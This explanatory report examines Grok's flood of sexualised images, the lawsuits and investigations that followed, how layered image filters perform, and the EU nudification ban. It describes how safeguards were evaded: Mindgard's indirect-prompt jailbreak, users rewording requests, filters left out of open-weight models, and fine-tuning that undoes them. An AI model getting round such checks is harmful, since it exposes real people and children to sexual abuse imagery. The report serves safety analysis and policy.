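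In June the magazine WIRED searched hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women, including a member of the US Congress. IBTimes UK reports that some had appeared on X only days earlier. The website does not show when each picture was made, so others may predate the restrictions. X and xAI took the material down after WIRED asked about it.

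WIRED also reported the best sign that the restrictions partly worked. Researchers told the magazine that the new filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people and that fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums complained about the tighter moderation. Their complaints suggest that the filters were blocking at least some requests, though the decline on X could also mean that people had moved to the app or lost interest.

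In July the security company Mindgard showed that Grok would still produce images of nude women and violent scenes from a prompt that did not openly ask for either. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok repeatedly refused the same prompt when Axios tried it, and that Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both results could be accurate. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, but a persistent user would probably still succeed. Mindgard's test did not involve pictures of real people, but its founder said the technique could be adapted to them.

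These tests show that the safeguards had gaps in February, June and July, but they don't show whether the gaps were shrinking, because the testers used different prompts and looked at different parts of the service. Measuring progress would require running the same large set of requests every month and publishing the share that succeeded.

### The case for a design choice

One explanation for the flood is that xAI decided not to build safeguards its competitors had. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and several of its subsidiaries under their states' consumer protection laws. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia attorney general's office, accuses the companies of failing to stop Grok from making sexualised images of people, including children, while promoting their platform as safe. No court has ruled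 on these claims.

Virginia's lawsuit relies partly on Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. They also allegedly told Grok that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age.

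Such instructions change which requests a model refuses without changing what it can produce. They can be sensible in conversations about medicine or fiction, where a suspicious assistant would turn away many people with honest questions. They are poorly suited to photo editing, because a user can have good intentions without having the consent of the person in the picture. The alleged guidance on age is also the opposite of OpenAI's practice of treating people as children when their age is in doubt. But nobody outside xAI appears to have compared Grok's photo edits with and without these instructions, so it is unknown how much the instructions contributed to the problem.

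There are also signs that xAI put little effort into safety. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users late in the year.

The January restrictions are stronger evidence than the size of the team. X blocked most of the obvious bikini requests to its Grok account about two weeks after launching the feature. If the company could do that so quickly under public pressure, it could probably have done it before the launch. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada came to a similar view in June. After an investigation, it found that xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by launching the tool without "appropriate safeguards from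 the outset". This is a regulator's finding, unlike the claims in the American lawsuits.

Virginia also argues that most major developers designed their products to prevent people from making sexualised images. WIRED's tests partly support this. Its reporters gave other assistants some of the requests that had produced sexualised pictures on Grok's website. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them, while Google's Gemini refused one but produced a picture for another.

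The comparison is biased, though, because the reporters started with requests that had already worked on Grok. A fair comparison would also include requests that had worked on the other assistants. WIRED's requests described staged fantasy scenes with celebrities, so they do not show how the competitors would have handled a plain request to put a stranger in a bikini. The tests also took place in June, whereas the flood was in January.

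### The company's account

SpaceX Super Intelligence blames users, saying in a statement on the day of the lawsuits that people who tried to make such material had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked around its safeguards. Gantert gives the fullest version of this account. The company says it screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards, reports offenders to the police where warranted, and adjusts its protections as users change their tactics. AsiaOne reports that it has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users.

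Some of this is plausible. Users did share ways around Grok's limits, and Virginia's lawsuit acknowledges this, although it blames the companies for responding slowly. WIRED found that people often described what they wanted indirectly, without explicit words. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, told Landers, Cuevas and Craig of the PBS NewsHour that even a company acting in good faith would find it very hard to build effective safeguards, because users are so inventive.

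But this account fits the later tests better than the flood of images in late December, when users did not need to be inventive. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes the requests as simple text prompts, and Bouchaud found that "bikini" and "clothing" were among the most common words in them. A filter that blocked only plain requests for a bikini would have caught many of them.

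The statement about screening describes the system as of November 2026, after almost a year of changes, and does not specify what the screening rejects. A company can screen every request and still permit millions of bikini pictures if its rules allow them. According to Malwarebytes, xAI in January called the sexualised images of minors an "isolated" problem and said it was fixing "lapses in safeguards", which is closer to admitting a fault in the system than to blaming users alone.

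Design choices better explain the millions of pictures that followed plain requests, while determined users better explain much of what got through after the restrictions. The dispute over these explanations matters in court because the lawsuits concern what the companies told the public about their safeguards. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. In May 2026 SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok.

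### What the case says about technical limits

Grok is poor evidence that skills are impossible to separate, because xAI is not known to have tried to separate them. The company wanted Grok to produce some nudity, and it has not published tests of a version without that ability. The case also does not show that training on user approval made Grok compliant. The instructions and product decisions described in the lawsuits could explain the flood of sexualised images without such training. To test whether the training contributed, outsiders would need to know what it rewarded.

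Mindgard's test is the clearest sign of a technical limit. The same technique had already produced graphic images in ChatGPT, even though OpenAI has much stricter rules on sexual content than xAI, so a permissive policy cannot be the whole reason it works. This suggests that image checks at different companies share weaknesses, though one technique is little evidence of how common those weaknesses are.

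A permissive policy also makes the technical problem harder. Pfefferkorn told Business Insider that a company without a hard line against unpleasant material faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Suppose 100 requests would each produce a nude picture of someone who looks under age, and a check on apparent age misses 3% of them. If the company allows nude pictures of adults, 3 of the 100 get through. If it forbids all nudity and a separate nudity check also misses 3%, only about 0.1 get through on average, because both checks have to miss the same picture. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which real classifiers may not do. Either way, a company that allows adult nudity has to rely on judging age and on telling real people from imaginary ones.

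In January, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over sexualised images of herself. She told CBS that Grok had acknowledged that she did not consent and promised to stop, but then produced more. If her account is right, the promise failed because a chatbot's reply in one conversation does not change the model's weights. Such a reply also has no effect on other users' requests unless the developer keeps an opt-out list, like the one OpenAI offered public figures.

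American law also limits how these models can be tested. Testers normally look for gaps by acting as malicious users would. Pfefferkorn points out that the law on CSAM makes no exception for research or testing, so a developer that tries to make its own model produce CSAM risks prosecution. She proposes legal protection for good-faith testing. The restriction applies to every developer and may explain some gaps in protecting children, but it did not prevent xAI from testing whether Grok would put a consenting adult employee in a bikini.

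### Where the investigations stand

The British media regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Among other things, it is examining whether X assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, tried to keep people from seeing illegal intimate images and CSAM, and removed illegal content quickly (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Before it can rule against X, Ofcom has to issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the site blocked in the United Kingdom.

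Ofcom welcomed the restrictions of 14 January but kept its investigation open. It was still publishing updates in October, nine months after the investigation began (Ofcom, 2026), and does not appear to have announced a final decision.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, who has studied how the law applies to Grok, described the outcome as still open on 3 December 2026. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect that week. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the law assessed Grok. In one, X classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it.

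By early December the Commission had fined only three companies under this law, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. One was X, which it fined €120 million, but that fine cannot have settled the Grok investigation if the outcome was still open.

Canada has finished its investigation but has little power to enforce the result. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened its complaints on 15 January and published its findings in June as *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). xAI told the office that it had added measures to stop users from altering people's clothes in photographs. The office replied that the companies had not shown that these measures worked. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI accepted some of the office's recommendations.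 When announcing the findings, the commissioner called for a new law that would let his office issue fines and binding orders.

The European investigation could still reveal what xAI's filters blocked in December 2025 and who set their rules. In January the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The order expires four weeks after Vergnolle's article unless the Commission extends it.

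## How well refusals and filters work when the skill stays in the model

If a model can still produce sexualised images, its provider has to block them some other way, as xAI tried to do with Grok in January 2026. Most large services combine several safeguards. The conversational model can refuse, classifiers check the request and any uploaded photograph, another check examines the finished picture, and the provider can suspend or report the user.

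### What each layer can know

The conversational model has the most context because it can use everything the user has written, including any reason given for the request. But it can't verify what the user says, such as a claim to be the person in the photograph.

Upload checks examine the photograph itself. Hash matching finds only pictures that someone has already identified as abusive, so providers use classifiers to detect new ones. OpenAI scans uploads with a classifier made by Thorn, an American child-safety organisation. Runway, which makes video models, describes a similar combination of hash matching and classifiers in *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

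*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a classifier for new CSAM. A company can train it on confirmed abuse images, which most organisations cannot legally possess, or combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The second method can miss abuse if the picture doesn't show the child's face or explicit nudity. Companies that buy these tools usually can't find out which kind they are getting, or how often it fails on AI-generated material or on people with different skin tones.

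The check on the finished picture is harder to evade with indirect wording because it examines the image itself. But it still has to estimate age from appearance, and it cannot determine whether the person shown consented.

The provider's account records can show patterns that are not visible in a single request. One request to put a woman in a bikini reveals little, but an account that uploads photographs of 30 different women in an evening looks suspicious. Even then, the provider doesn't know whether the women consented unless it asks them.

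Account limits also make repeated attempts slower and riskier. If a filter stops 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At one attempt a minute, that takes about two and a half hours. If every blocked attempt led to a day's suspension, the same number of attempts would take about five months. OpenAI introduced such a suspension in November 2026 for attempts to obtain sexual material involving children. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that ChatGPT removes the conversation, shows a warning and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the police. These limits have much less effect on a user who can easily open new accounts.

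### What developers have measured

In March 2025 OpenAI tested the GPT-4o image feature on thousands of conversations in which people had tried to get around its safeguards. With the checks alone, the system avoided a forbidden result 95.5% of the time. Letting the conversational model refuse as well raised this to 97.1%, which removed about a third of the remaining forbidden results, but it also raised the share of legitimate requests turned away from 5.9% to 14.4%. Ordinary users probably met fewer refusals, because the legitimate requests in this test came from people trying to get around the safeguards.

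OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much each check caught in a test of the company's next generation of image models. The test used prompts written to elicit forbidden pictures of all kinds, including violent ones. OpenAI let the model draw and recorded which pictures its checks would have stopped. In "thinking" mode, the model reasons before it draws, and OpenAI has trained it to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture.

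| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden pictures caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Forbidden pictures caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Forbidden pictures caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |

OpenAI reports that more than 99% of outputs were safe in both modes, but most of those outputs were harmless pictures that needed no check. The checks missed one in eight of the forbidden pictures drawn in thinking mode. This is probably because thinking mode had already dealt with the obvious requests, leaving the checks with harder cases, though OpenAI does not say so.

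In OpenAI's September test of sexual prompts, the failure rate was 0.52% for the more detailed Images 2.5 model, 1.04% for the other Images 2.5 model and 2.07% for the older Images 2.0. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in pictures let through was statistically significant. The test was small. OpenAI does not state the number of prompts, but all its percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193, in which the three models let through one, two and four pictures. If that is right, a model with one failure could have a true failure rate of almost 3%.

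The results also depend on the test. For Images 2.0, the overall share of forbidden pictures that would have reached the user was 0.9% in standard mode in the April test, but 1.64% when OpenAI used the model as a baseline in September. So these figures can't be compared closely across documents, let alone companies.

Neither document gives a separate figure for sexualised edits of real people. In September, OpenAI grouped "compromising depictions of real people" with other content, including religious satire, and the more detailed model let through forbidden pictures on 1.64% of the prompts in that combined category.

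Outside researchers have found much lower rates of safe output with two other models. *A Safety Report* tested them on T2ISafety, a public set of prompts covering many kinds of harm. Google's Nano Banana Pro produced safe results 52% of the time, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time. Nano Banana Pro often changed a request so that it could draw something safer, while Seedream tended to either block a request or produce a harmful picture. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content, so these averages are poor evidence of how the models handle sexual images. They also do not show that OpenAI's model is safer, because the prompts and the definition of harm were different.

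OpenAI's two 2026 documents also omit the over-refusal rate. A service could block everything forbidden by refusing every request, so without that rate, readers can't tell whether a better score came from better judgement or a stricter threshold.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than abusive ones if abuse is rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 50,000 (0.5%) are abusive. A filter that stops 98% of the abusive requests blocks 49,000 and lets 1,000 through. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,950,000 legitimate requests, that adds 99,500 blocks. Only 33% of the 148,500 blocked requests are then abusive.

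If abuse were ten times rarer, fewer than 5% of the same filter's blocks would be correct, because there would be far less abuse to find. Even at the original rate, if the provider suspended a user at every block, about two thirds of the suspensions would follow a legitimate request. A provider therefore needs better evidence to suspend someone than to block a picture.

A second check can improve either figure, depending on whether the provider blocks a request when at least one check flags it or only when both do. The table assumes that each check has the same error rates as the filter above. "Half shared" means that the two checks have half of their mistakes in common.

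| Arrangement | Abusive requests let through | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,000 | 99,500 | 33% |
| Either can block, errors unrelated | 20 | 198,005 | 20% |
| Either can block, errors half shared | 500 | 149,250 | 25% |
| Both must object, errors unrelated | 1,980 | 995 | 98% |
| Both must object, errors half shared | 1,500 | 49,750 | 49% |

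If either check can block a request and their errors are unrelated, the number of abusive requests that get through falls from 1,000 to 20. If the checks share half their mistakes, 500 get through. Shared mistakes also reduce the main benefit of blocking only when both checks flag a request, which is that fewer legitimate users are blocked.

OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 allow an estimate of how related the errors of its prompt and image checks are. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 forbidden pictures. If the errors had been unrelated, the prompt check would have caught about 67 of these and missed 20. It caught 60 and missed 27, so the errors overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict. In thinking mode, unrelated errors would have left about 56 pictures, close to the actual 58. That is encouraging, but OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts. Someone who keeps rewording a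 request is more likely than a fixed test to find cases where both checks fail.

Adding checks reduces mistakes about what a picture shows, but checks tend to make the same mistakes when a company trains them on the same examples or when the case itself is doubtful, such as a person who could be 17 or 20. More checks don't help establish consent. If a man uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a picture of her in a bikini, neither the prompt nor the finished picture shows whether she agreed, however many checks examine them.

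People can review some alerts before anyone acts on them. When OpenAI released a CSAM classifier for other organisations in November 2026, it reported that human reviewers had confirmed 72% of the alerts as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. OpenAI also estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the 72% applies to that comparison, about 37% of the older tool's alerts were correct. These figures don't measure how much abuse both tools miss.

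### Art, medicine and sex education

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for a few users. In the worked example, the filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. Suppose 2% of legitimate requests, or 199,000, involve nudity or sex for an ordinary purpose, such as a life drawing, a leaflet on breast self-examination or a diagram of how to use a condom. If nine tenths of the false alarms fall on these requests, the filter blocks 89,550 of them, or 45%. An art student or a nurse would find the service nearly useless for such work, even though the provider could truthfully report an error rate of 1%.

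The shares in this example are invented. OpenAI's published results don't report art, medicine and sex education separately, so they don't show whether the real burden is this large. But wrongful blocks are probably somewhat concentrated in these subjects, because a filter for sexual content is unlikely to block a picture of something unrelated, such as a bridge. Age checks that treat doubtful cases as children place a similar burden on adults who look young.

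Replacing refusals with harmless pictures can hide failures on legitimate requests. The safeguard works when a model answers a request for an abusive picture by drawing a clothed figure, but it fails a medical illustrator who asks for an accurate diagram and gets the same figure. A count of blocked requests would miss that failure. A fair test would collect several hundred legitimate requests from artists, doctors and teachers, and ask them whether the results were usable.

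Providers can refuse fewer legitimate requests by considering context. A request for a labelled anatomical cross-section is easier to approve than one for a realistic photograph, because a user who lies about a medical purpose can't easily turn a cross-section into a convincing picture of a colleague. Banning sexualised edits of uploaded photographs while permitting drawings of invented adults would protect many real people and restrict artists only slightly, although it would also stop people from making such edits to pictures of themselves.

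### What changes when users have the weights

All these layers depend on the provider running the model. In a closed-weight service, the provider can link each request to an account and fix a filter within hours when users find a gap. The provider's rules limit this protection, as Grok's bikini pictures showed, and it lasts only while the weights stay private.

Some developers release open-weight image models with filters that screen each request and each finished picture. The filters are separate from the model, so someone who runs it on their own computer can leave them out. That person also has no account that could be suspended, and nobody else sees their requests. Later improvements to the filters don't change copies that people have already downloaded.

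The effects of data filtering stay with a downloaded model, but a short round of further training can undo them, as Creţu and colleagues showed. Some filters are still useful after the weights are released, because many people use open-weight models through websites that can screen requests just as OpenAI does. Filters may also deter people who lack the skill or determination to remove them.

### What the European ban requires

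The European Union's new ban mostly covers systems that lack safeguards, but it also forbids some systems outright because of their purpose. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced the ban by amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, which covers two kinds of material. The first is realistic material that shows an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or shows the person in "sexually explicit activities", without that person's explicit consent. The second is CSAM as defined in an existing EU directive. A system that generates or manipulates either kind falls under the ban if it meets one of two conditions.

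The first condition is that the system is intended to produce such material. A nudification app meets this condition, and adding safeguards would not make the app legal.

The second condition applies to general-purpose assistants. It is met only if producing the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or features, without "significant technical modification". The system must also be found to lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent this outcome and correct misuse that people observe or report.

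The law therefore allows a provider to keep a general assistant that could generate forbidden pictures, provided its safeguards are good enough. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards, neither of which removes the skill from the model. Removing the skill might still help a provider comply, because the forbidden pictures would no longer be a foreseeable result.

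The filter in the worked example stops 98% of abusive requests but lets 1,000 through. Because the quoted provisions set no percentage for "reliably", a regulator could reasonably consider that a success or a failure. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

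For open-weight models, it is also unclear whether downloading a model and leaving out its filters counts as a significant technical modification under the second condition. If it doesn't, a developer that relies on filters alone may be breaking the law. Further training is more likely to count, even though it can take little work.

As worded, the ban seems to miss many of the pictures Grok made. A photograph altered to show a woman in an opaque bikini sexualises her but may not show her intimate parts. The ban is more likely to cover transparent clothing. Under the rule on adults, an edit counts as manipulation only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or changes the nature of explicit activities.

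Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular picture. A user ticking a box to say they have permission would hardly meet that standard, because the consent must come from the person shown. A provider that wants to allow realistic nude edits would need to confirm consent with that person directly. Most providers will probably find it easier to refuse all such edits.

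The ban is narrower for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work, and applies only if they use the system to make the forbidden material. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two.

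### Testing for material that is illegal to make

To show that its safeguards are reliable, a provider would normally attack them and count the failures, but with CSAM each failure creates an illegal image. US law makes no exception for testing, as Pfefferkorn pointed out in the Grok case. The EU's ban on systems that produce CSAM allows defences that already exist in national law, but the quoted wording does not itself permit testing, so its legality may vary by country.

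Researchers can use lawful stand-ins, such as the children wearing glasses in the filtering experiment, but a filter may treat the real material differently. Providers can also test the parts separately, checking whether the system refuses written requests and whether it recognises nudity in adults. These tests can miss failures that appear only when the parts are combined.

François and colleagues propose a lawful way to test CSAM classifiers. A trusted body, such as America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, would keep verified abuse images on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive error rates without seeing the images. This would fill a large gap, because François and colleagues report that suppliers publish almost nothing about how well their classifiers work. OpenAI has since listed a model card for its own classifier on its *Deployment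 safety* page. But the closed server could only test whether a classifier recognises existing images, and testing whether an image generator can produce new ones requires trying to generate them.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce CSAM. Testers are legally protected only if this power is in force and they have an authorisation under it, and it would be unsafe to assume that both are already in place.

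Authorised testing would leave uncertainty about rare failures. If testers made 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 50,000 abusive requests would produce about 150 illegal pictures. To lower the limit to 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes, and they would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model or its filters.
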